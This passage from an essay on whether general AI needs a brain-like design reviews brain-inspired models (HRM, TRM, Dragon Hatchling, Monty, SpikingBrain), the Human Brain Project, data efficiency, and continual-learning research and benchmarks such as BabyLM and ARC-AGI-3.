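| Sudoku-Extreme | 55.0% | 87.4% | 91.2% |

Mixing fast and slow processes therefore helps, as Wang and colleagues thought, but Glass and colleagues think it helps for a different reason. In their view, slow components make it harder for a network to memorise its training puzzles, of which there were only 1,000 for Sudoku. Engineers had already been building networks with several speeds for years.

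The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) won the top paper award in the 2025 ARC Prize competition, but it is a specialist model. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo et al., 2025) found that a substantial part of its score came from solving many altered copies of each puzzle and taking a vote among the answers. ARC Prize (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.5, a general-purpose LLM that can also write software, scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2.

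### Pathway's Dragon Hatchling

The company Pathway has carried the brain comparison into language. Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025), in *The Dragon Hatchling*, describe a language model, BDH, made of artificial neurons that interact locally and are mostly inactive at any moment. Its working memory follows Hebb's idea. When activity Y in one neuron precedes activity X in another, the connection between them grows by

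change in connection = Y × X

If the two activities are 0.5 and 0.4, the connection grows by 0.2. These connections change while the model reads, and they last for up to hundreds of tokens. Like an LLM, BDH also has ordinary weights that stay fixed after training.

BDH roughly matched GPT-2-type transformers when trained on the same data, at sizes from 10 million to a billion weights. This shows that a model with a Hebbian working memory can model language competently, but matching a design from 2019 gives engineers little reason to switch. The version of BDH that runs on ordinary AI chips uses linear attention, a known engineering method that stores associations by much the same multiplication as a Hebbian memory, so the brain-like and engineering descriptions largely fit the same computation.

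Pathway (2026) reports that BDH solved 97.4% of about 250,000 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, while three leading LLMs solved none. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the LLMs date from early 2025 and Pathway took their scores from the HRM paper. Pathway also acknowledges that an LLM may write a program to solve the puzzle, though it regards this as avoiding the task. That objection matters little if AGI is defined by what a machine can do. A high score also does not require a brain-inspired design. Glass and colleagues list a score of 99.90% for a system based on diffusion, the technique behind many image generators, although differences in training and test puzzles make exact comparisons unreliable.

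*BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later system with 150 million weights scored 29.5% on the public ARC-AGI-1 set. That is lower than HRM's score but more interesting, because BDH-CQ had never trained on examples from the test puzzles. It learned each rule from the examples in its input, without changing its weights. It cost about $0.0007 per puzzle. The cheapest setting of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 34.2% and cost about 11 times as much, after a price cut in July.

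Engdahl and colleagues also tested how well the model could apply what it had learned to larger problems. After examples of sorting two to four bars by height, it sorted five bars almost perfectly but got only 1 of 24 answers right with eight. When it had to copy a shape to more places than the examples had shown, it got all 48 answers right.

Pathway's paper calls the design "brain-inspired but not brain-imitative". Co-authors at New York University and Bielik AI reproduced the main score without access to the weights, but Pathway keeps the exact update rules secret. Outsiders therefore can't measure what the Hebbian memory contributes by removing it, the way ARC Prize did with HRM's hierarchy.

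### Monty, a cognitive-map planner and SpikingBrain

Other groups have borrowed larger structures from the brain. Monty, from Jeff Hawkins's Thousand Brains Project, is built from copies of one module that imitates a cortical column, a narrow vertical section of the cortex. Each module moves a sensor over an object and stores what it detects at each position. Several modules can then vote on what the object is and which way it is facing.

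In 2025 Niels Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty on 77 simulated household objects. They reported that it learned with far less computation than a vision transformer and was better at learning new objects without forgetting earlier ones. These advantages follow from the design, which stores a separate model of each object. But the task was narrow. Standard vision networks can identify thousands of categories in ordinary photographs, with cluttered backgrounds and changing light, and Monty has not been shown to do this.

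Wolfgang Maass, a computer scientist at Graz University of Technology, works on planning. In 2024 Christoph Stöckl, Yukun Yang and Maass described a network that learns a cognitive map, an internal layout of a problem, by predicting what it will observe after each action. Its learning rule is local and doesn't need backpropagation. The network gives each situation a position on the map and each action a direction, so that

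next position ≈ current position + direction of the action

To plan, the model picks the available action that points most nearly towards the goal. If the goal lies three steps east and one step north, east scores 3 and north scores 1, so it goes east first. On abstract networks of linked points, this rule found routes nearly as short as those of the best conventional planning algorithms. A version from 2026 adds randomness, so it can generate different routes to the same goal.

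This is one of the better examples of a brain-inspired method that works for the reason its designers gave. However, the conventional algorithms it nearly matched date from the 1950s and 1960s. The experiments also supplied the situations and actions, and deciding what counts as a situation or an action is the hard part of planning in the open world.

SpikingBrain, which researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced in 2025, is among the largest models to use spikes. One version has 7 billion weights and another has 76 billion. The smaller version kept about 90% of the performance of Qwen2.5-7B, the standard LLM it was made from. With an input of 4 million tokens, it took less than a hundredth as long as Qwen2.5-7B to start producing output. About 69% of its spike signals were zero, which could save energy on suitable chips.

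SpikingBrain started with Qwen's trained weights. Converting them took only about 150 billion more tokens, while Qwen's own training had used trillions. The result shows that a network can keep most of an LLM's ability after switching to spikes, but not that spikes help it learn that ability. SpikingBrain's speed on long inputs comes mainly from a form of attention that needs less computation, which models without spikes also use.

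### The Human Brain Project

All of these designs simplify the brain drastically. The neuroscientist Henry Markram instead proposed to reproduce its biology in detail, and in 2009 he said that a simulated human brain could be ready within ten years. The European Union launched the Human Brain Project in 2013 with Markram as its leading figure, and the project spent about €600 million over ten years.

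In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the Human Brain Project's aims and management. Many thought nobody knew enough about the brain to simulate it usefully. A mediator largely agreed with the critics, and the project replaced its leadership and gave up the goal of simulating a whole human brain. By the time it ended in 2023, it had produced detailed brain atlases, shared databases and medical models, and had helped pay for computers with brain-like hardware.

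Markram's separate Blue Brain Project in Switzerland came closest to his original plan. In 2015 it published a simulation of a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The model reproduced several activity patterns that researchers had seen in real tissue, but it didn't learn to do anything useful.

This is strong evidence that collecting biological detail alone doesn't lead to intelligence, at least at that scale and with what researchers knew then. It is much weaker evidence against brain-like AGI, because supporters of that approach want to find the brain's algorithm and leave out most of the biology, and because most of the money went to neuroscience and computing infrastructure rather than to building AI.

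### Small budgets and partial copies

Supporters of brain-like AI can reply that their designs have never had a fair chance. TRM's training for ARC-AGI took about three days on four of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip can perform up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which gives at most

4 × 260,000 seconds × 10¹⁵ operations a second ≈ 10²¹ operations

GPT-4's training took about 20,000 times as much. Some LLM abilities appeared only after developers scaled the models up enormously, and nobody has scaled HRM, Monty or Maass's planner nearly that far. Today's chips also suit the transformer better.

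The reply explains why these systems don't compete with LLMs in general ability, but not why they rarely beat simpler networks of the same size. A good design can show its value with little computation. The first large transformer took only about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations to train in 2017, probably fewer than TRM, and it beat the best existing systems at translating English into German before transformers attracted heavy investment. HRM's hierarchy was also tested with little computation, but it scored only about five points higher than an ordinary transformer. More computation alone might not help TRM, since its accuracy on Sudoku fell when Jolicoeur-Martineau doubled the number of layers.

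A second reply is that none of these machines copies all the brain's main principles. HRM borrows processing at different speeds, BDH uses a Hebbian memory, Monty copies the cortical column, and Maass's network copies the cognitive map. None combines a cortex-like learner with a hippocampus and inborn teaching signals. If the principles work only in combination, each will look useless when tested alone. The reply is correct, so the sufficiency claim remains untested.

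However, some borrowed features have helped on their own, as convolutional networks did in image recognition and replay did in the Atari program. It is therefore reasonable to expect that at least some others will too, and to treat a particular feature's failure to help on its own as modest evidence against it. The record is more direct evidence about feasibility. Researchers have often guessed wrong about which features matter, and in HRM's case they found out only because the code was public and someone else ran the ablations.

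Investors are now paying for larger attempts. Flourish raised $500 million in 2026 to derive AI from neural circuits. Counting a dollar as a euro, that is more than 80% of what the Human Brain Project spent in a decade. Like Oak Lab, Flourish is a bet on an approach, and the size of the investment is not evidence that the approach works. Better evidence would be a Flourish system that outperformed a transformer with the same data and computing power, and lost its advantage when researchers removed the circuit derived from the brain.

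## Whether human learning speed and lifelong learning call for a brain-like design

Other investors are backing companies that want to reproduce human abilities LLMs seem to lack. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that Flapping Airplanes has raised $180 million to build AI that learns from far less data. Jerry Tworek, who left OpenAI to found Core Automation, wants models that need a hundredth of the data today's models use and keep learning from experience.

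Data efficiency and continual learning are probably the best candidates for abilities that only a brain-like design could provide. They would support the claim that AGI requires such a design if AGI needs these abilities and other designs can neither reproduce them nor make up for their absence.

### How much more text an LLM reads than a child hears

Flapping Airplanes estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives a smaller gap. Children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, and LLMs typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many.

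The difference comes partly from the choice of model. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on a child's quantity of text, uses Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained in 2022. Its website says that Chinchilla read 1.4 trillion words, over 10,000 for each word a 13-year-old has heard. DeepMind was counting tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word, but the ratio still comes to about 10,000. Alibaba trained Qwen3, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens:

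36 × 10¹² tokens × 0.75 words per token ÷ 10⁸ words = 270,000

That is within Flapping Airplanes' range. For a five-year-old who has heard 20 million words, the ratio is about 1.4 million.

These figures compare how much data each learner took in, not how efficiently each learned from it. Qwen3 also learned chemistry, law, programming and more than a hundred languages, so some of the extra text gave it extra knowledge. A fair comparison would measure how much data each learner needs to reach the same level of skill.

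A child also learns from much more than words. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, or 1.25 million bytes. A 13-year-old has been awake for roughly 240 million seconds, so at that rate one eye has sent the brain about 3 × 10¹⁴ bytes. At about 4 bytes per token, Qwen3's training text comes to 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes, about half as much.

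Including evolution can change the ratio even more, depending on how one counts its contribution. The genome holds at most 0.78 gigabytes, which is negligible next to the data the eye delivers. The addition is much larger if one counts the data that animals received over the hundreds of millions of years in which natural selection shaped the genome. If one line of ancestors spent half of the last 500 million years awake, with eyes that sent data at a hundredth the rate of ours, they would have received about 10²⁰ bytes.

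| What counts as a person's data | Amount | Qwen3's training text in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Words heard by age 13 | 10⁸ words | 270,000 times as much |
| Signals from one eye by age 13 | 3 × 10¹⁴ bytes | Half as much |
| Signals from the eyes of one line of ancestors | 10²⁰ bytes | About a millionth as much |

None of these ratios is the true one. Most of what the eye sends is repetitive, and little of it helps a child learn grammar. Children born blind learn to talk at close to the usual age, so vision can't explain most of the advantage in language. The ancestral figure is even rougher, because animals don't pass on what they saw, and selection only kept the genes of those that survived and bred. The figure is still a useful reminder that much of a child's efficiency may come from inborn learning methods.

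### Training on a child's quantity of text

BabyLM makes the fairer comparison by limiting the training data. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) sets out the current rules. In the main English track, a model may train on 100 million words and process at most a billion in total, counting repeats. In a smaller track, those limits are 10 million and 100 million.

One of the main tests, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people agree with the expected answers about 89% of the time. GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, scored about 86%. It scored only about 58% on a test of everyday knowledge about the world, where guessing also scores 50%.

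More recent results show no clear advance on that grammar score. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score on the 2026 leaderboard was 80.75% as of 6 May. That was early in the competition, and GPT-BERT won before the organisers limited training on the same text repeatedly, which had been raising scores. The same paper reports 85.97% for its own model on a similar test in Quebec French.

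A neural network can therefore learn most of the grammar in these tests from text containing as many words as a child encounters. This weakens the claim that language learning requires a brain-like design. The poor result on everyday knowledge is less surprising, since children learn much of that by seeing and handling things.

But adding pictures hasn't yet helped much. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report that no entry beat the organisers' own text-and-image models in 2024, and that such models were still difficult to train a year later. Imitating childhood in other ways has also had limited success. The most popular strategy in 2025 was to order the training material, often from easy to hard, but the best entries changed the network's design or its training goal. One winner used diffusion, which has no obvious counterpart in a child's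 learning.

Charpentier and colleagues also found a more serious gap. They had hoped to test models with prompts alone, without further training for each task. But 100 million words was too little for models to reliably develop *in-context learning*, the ability to pick up a task from the input without changing their weights. Catherine Olsson and colleagues had found in 2022 that the circuits behind this ability form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, more than the BabyLM rules allow even with repeats. A child can learn the rules of a new game from a brief explanation long before hearing that many words. LLMs can also learn this way, but they need far more data to acquire the ability.

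### Catastrophic forgetting

Continual learning is difficult for neural networks because they store many skills in the same weights. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network to add one to other numbers and then taught it to add two. It soon lost the ability to add one, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*.

A single artificial neuron is enough to see why it happens. Suppose the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and both weights are 0.5. For task A, the input (1, 1) correctly gives 1. Task B then requires an output of 0 for the input (1, 0). Training on B alone reduces w₁ to 0, and the output for A falls to 0.5. In general, a training step on B changes the output for A by

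change = −η × e × (x_A · x_B)

where η is the step size, e is the error on B and x_A · x_B measures how much the two inputs overlap. If they don't overlap, learning B leaves A alone. If they do, the usual remedy is to keep practising the old task, as the brain may do when the hippocampus replays memories.

### Loss of plasticity and continual backpropagation

A network can also lose its ability to learn new things. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that this *loss of plasticity* happens gradually in standard deep learning. They turned the ImageNet photographs into a long series of tasks. In each one, a network had to tell two kinds of object apart, with 600 training pictures of each. The network kept most of its weights between tasks but got a new output layer.

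A well-tuned network's accuracy fell from 89% on early tasks to 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as that of a network with no hidden layers. The later tasks were no harder, so the network had become worse at learning. In another experiment, an 18-layer network that learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, five at a time, was about five percentage points less accurate by the end than a network trained from scratch on all 100.

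As training went on, some units stopped responding to anything, weights grew large, and the remaining units became less varied. The researchers' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, adds a small step to ordinary training:

1. It rates each hidden unit by a running average of its activity, ignoring the sign, times the total size of its outgoing weights.
2. It occasionally replaces one of the lowest-rated units with a new one that has random incoming weights.
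3. It sets the new unit's outgoing weights to zero, so the network's answers don't suddenly change.
4. It protects the new unit from replacement until the unit has had time to become useful.

Replacements are rare. In one layer of 512 units, the researchers replaced a fraction of 10⁻⁵ at each update:

512 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 0.005 units per update, or one unit every 200 updates

Networks trained with continual backpropagation kept their ability to learn new tasks. The method doesn't prevent forgetting, and the experiments didn't test whether the networks remembered earlier tasks. It also doesn't copy any known process in the cortex, since adults replace few if any cortical neurons, although they do form and lose synapses. So engineers could preserve a network's ability to learn without a theory of how brains preserve theirs.

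### What scale and pretraining solve

The AI researcher Andrew Lampinen thinks both problems have become less important for large models. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026), he points out that developers train an LLM in several stages, on very different material. This wouldn't work if each stage destroyed what the model had learned before or left it unable to learn more.

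He gives several reasons why it works. In wider networks, training on different tasks changes sets of weights that overlap less, which reduces the overlap term in the formula above. Models that have already learned from a broad range of data forget less than models trained from scratch, and this benefit grows with model size. Some apparent forgetting is also shallow, because the inner layers still represent the old task and only the output layers need retraining. Common techniques, such as pulling weights back towards zero during training, help preserve plasticity.

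This is good evidence that LLMs can withstand a few large changes in their training data, but weaker evidence that they could keep learning for decades. Dohare's networks declined over hundreds or thousands of tasks, while an LLM goes through only a few training stages. Developers also mix old material into later stages and measure the results before release. An assistant that learned on its own from each day's work would have neither safeguard unless someone built them in.

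Lampinen thinks the larger remaining weakness is *cumulative learning*, in which each skill makes the next one easier to learn. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and the new concept may improve their grasp of the earlier ones. LLMs have practised an enormous number of tasks, but they don't learn a new field as efficiently as one would expect from that experience. They also can't reliably use what they learn in one conversation in the next. But Lampinen doesn't think AI needs continual learning for every goal, since models that learn a field inefficiently can still make discoveries in it.

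### Byrnes's argument from fixed weights

Byrnes thinks this weakness is built into LLMs. In 2026 he argued that a model can't acquire the ability to learn continually by imitating people who have it. He uses "continual learning" to include developing new ways of thinking as well as remembering facts. AlphaZero, for example, developed new ways of playing as its weights changed over millions of games. A person who spends 20 years in a profession also comes to think about it differently, and Byrnes says no set of notes could give a 15-year-old the same expertise.

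Byrnes's main example is a program that learns the video game *Breakout* by trial and error. Suppose developers train a transformer to predict every move the program makes as it progresses from beginner to expert, then freeze the transformer's weights. Byrnes accepts that the transformer could copy the moves it saw, but doesn't believe it would keep improving as the original program would, because it would have to simulate millions of changes to another network's weights using only its own temporary activity.

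Information moves only upwards through a transformer's layers, which makes this harder. At each new token, layer 4 can use what the first three layers computed for earlier tokens, but not what layer 7 computed. A model with 100 layers can therefore take at most about 100 steps in sequence before it produces a token. Byrnes thinks this is too few for ideas that build on one another.

Byrnes proposes a test with linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. Developers would train an LLM on data that contained no linear algebra or anything derived from it, then put several textbooks on the subject in its input. He predicts that the LLM couldn't answer difficult questions that the books don't answer, or develop the subject further. To understand eigenvectors, a reader must already understand how matrices multiply, and the LLM would have to work out all these concepts again every time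 it produced a token. A student would need weeks or months to learn the subject, but would then have the concepts stored in their synapses.

Nobody has run this experiment. It would be expensive, and removing every trace of linear algebra from the training data would be hard because so much of science and computing uses it.

### Whether written notes remove the limit

The most direct reply to Byrnes is that LLMs write as they think. Each token goes back into the bottom layer, so a conclusion from the top of the network can become the starting point for more work. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can take up to

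100 × 10,000 = 1,000,000 steps in sequence

One of Byrnes's readers suggested that a model could write itself a good explanation of a matrix, which its lower layers could then use to understand eigenvectors. The stored activations from that explanation would serve much the same purpose as updated weights. Reinforcement learning could train models to write explanations that work well for them, and to try another when one fails.

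Byrnes answered that such notes only add pages to the textbook, because the model must still interpret them with the same fixed weights each time it produces a token. If no textbook could explain eigenvectors within one pass through the network, the model couldn't write itself one that did. The reader thought a suitable text might exist for a strong enough model, but agreed current models were bad at this kind of learning.

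The reply refutes the claim that a fixed number of layers makes long chains of reasoning impossible, but a practical difficulty remains because each written token carries little information. A token chosen from 100,000 possibilities carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 17 bits, while the activity inside a large model consists of thousands of numbers. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model can compress a new concept into words that it can later interpret.

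Byrnes had supported his view by citing mathematicians who thought that LLMs hadn't invented useful new concepts. Moshkovitz described a code in the Unique Games proof of autumn 2026 as "completely new", which counts against this. That same autumn, Claude solved the invariant subspace problem by adapting a construction it had read only days before. As far as outsiders know, neither model's weights changed while it worked. These systems can evidently do more with new ideas than Byrnes expected. But both had learned a vast amount of related mathematics in training, so they didn't have to learn a whole subject whose basic terms were unfamiliar, as his linear algebra test requires.

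### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning on a smaller scale. A player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Each game has several levels, and later ones often change the rules. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for a level:

score = (human's actions ÷ AI's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

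An AI scores 1% if it needs 100 actions where a person needs 10. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1% overall.

In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% when the testers also preserved its reasoning state between requests and let it condense long conversations, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The weights were the same in both setups, so the difference came from what the model could carry forward.

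Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With the reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% when it kept its state and 35.2% when it didn't. Keeping the state also reduced the cost of the best run from about $26,000 to $19,000. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar pattern for an earlier model, which scored 7.8% in the official setup and 38.3% when OpenAI kept its chain of thought, though OpenAI ran the second test itself on public games.

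In one run with its state preserved, Astra took an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. This complicates the claim that people are 100,000 times more data-efficient. Astra needed an enormous amount of data to become a good learner, but once trained, it learned these games from less experience than people did. Developers can train it once and then use it in millions of situations.

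*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) tested whether written files alone could serve as a model's memory between turns. The software logged every action and its result. At each turn, a model with fixed weights could read the log, write notes and run programs, but it retained nothing else from earlier turns. The best of seven runs, using Claude Opus 5, cleared all 183 public levels and scored 99.95%. A model therefore doesn't need to retain a hidden reasoning state between turns if it has a complete record and can write programs to search it.

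The files also show how the agent learned. Across the seven runs, it abandoned 74% of the programs it had written before a change of level. It kept some general rules by copying or retyping them into new programs, but dropped details such as the size of the old board. It left the old claims in its notes unchanged, added corrections below them, and used the log to settle contradictions.

The worst mistakes came from values that were right on one level and wrong on the next. The agent eventually solved this by writing programs that required a new value for each level. This resembles how people learn which parts of a lesson are general, and the agent did it without any change to its weights.

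The method still depended on a capable model, and with the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B it cleared at most 42 levels. Each game also had its own files, so the agent couldn't use what it had learned in one game to play another. The benchmark's games are short and have exact rules, which makes them a poor test of the decades-long learning that Byrnes has in mind.

### Learning across longer series of tasks

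*Continual Learning Bench* uses more realistic tasks. In one of its six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with misleading labels. It can run up to 15 exploratory searches per question and scores higher if it runs fewer. An agent that remembers how the database stores prices, for example, doesn't have to search for that again. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

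Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran each system twice, once with its earlier experience and once starting fresh on every problem. They measured how much of the possible improvement the experience produced:

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, the gain is 15 of the remaining 60 points, or 25%. The best system tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history left in its input, had a gain of 25.4%. Special memory systems mostly did worse. One that maintained a "playbook" of lessons had a gain of 8.6% and cost twice as much to run as the best system.

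Agents often held on to an early mistake despite feedback that it was wrong. On a task about disease outbreaks, they learned almost nothing, apparently because coincidences in the data misled them. These are failures of learning, but the models date from spring 2026. GPT-5.4, which had the second-highest score, got 0.26% on ARC-AGI-3 in March, six months before Astra got 99.9%. The results are therefore weak evidence of what the newest models can do.

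Adding memory can also make an agent worse. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that a growing store returns irrelevant entries and lessons that no longer apply. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested agents on a series of programming repairs. On a scale from 0 to 1, an agent with separate memories for different kinds of task scored 0.063 higher than one with a common memory, but only 0.055 higher than one that never updated its memory. The agent with the common memory therefore did slightly worse than the one that never updated its memory.

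Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, designed series of tasks in which earlier solutions, evidence or methods were sure to be useful later. These series showed clear differences between memory designs. On ordinary series, the designs hardly differed, and memory often helped little and sometimes did harm. A low gain on an ordinary benchmark may therefore mean there was little to carry over, but the harm shows that agents also have trouble judging which lessons apply.

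Using notes well is partly a skill that models can learn. *SCLATE* (2026) compared ten combinations of agent software and memory and found that an added memory system didn't reliably beat the one the agent already had. But when the researchers trained a small model to use its tools and memory, the share of problems it solved on a standard programming test rose by 16.7 percentage points, and it read far fewer lines of files. Better use of notes may depend more on better training than on a new kind of memory.

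### Whether retraining can do the rest

Developers can also put new knowledge into the weights by retraining. A model could keep notes for a few weeks or months, and its developers could then train the next version on the best of them. This resembles the division of labour between the hippocampus and the cortex, though with far longer delays. Many models now accept about a million tokens of input, or 750,000 words. Someone who hears and reads 20,000 words a day would reach that limit in 37 days, so an assistant with the same workload would need summaries or searchable files to last until the next retraining.

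Lampinen describes transferring the knowledge by *context distillation*, in which a model makes predictions with certain notes in its input, then trains until it makes the same predictions without them. In February 2026 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented a faster method, a network that reads a document and immediately produces a small set of extra weights for an LLM. Updating a separate model for every user is still expensive, and somebody has to decide which experiences are worth learning from, because a system that trained on its own mistakes could make them permanent.

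Byrnes doubts that a group of LLMs could invent a new field and train themselves on it with no outside help. He expects real continual learning to come from programs that keep changing a model's weights. Even if he is right that the weights must keep changing, it doesn't follow that they must change as synapses do. Continual backpropagation changes weights throughout use, and an LLM could train itself every night by ordinary backpropagation, both without a cortex-like algorithm.

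For work that lasts hours or weeks and leaves a good written record, memory and retrieval can already replace much of what a person would learn, as they did for Astra and Wu's agent in games. Nobody has shown that they can replace years of growing expertise, even with regular retraining. Existing tests are far too short to show this, and LLMs look weakest at cumulative learning. That is a good reason to study how brains learn cumulatively, but not to conclude that only a brain-like machine could.

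Human data efficiency supports a similar conclusion. Children show that a learner can become fluent, and able to learn quickly from others, with a tiny fraction of the words an LLM is trained on. A machine that learned as efficiently would have its greatest advantage where data is scarce and slow to collect, as in robotics or the treatment of rare diseases. In mathematics and programming, developers have made up for inefficient learning with more text, practice problems and computing power.
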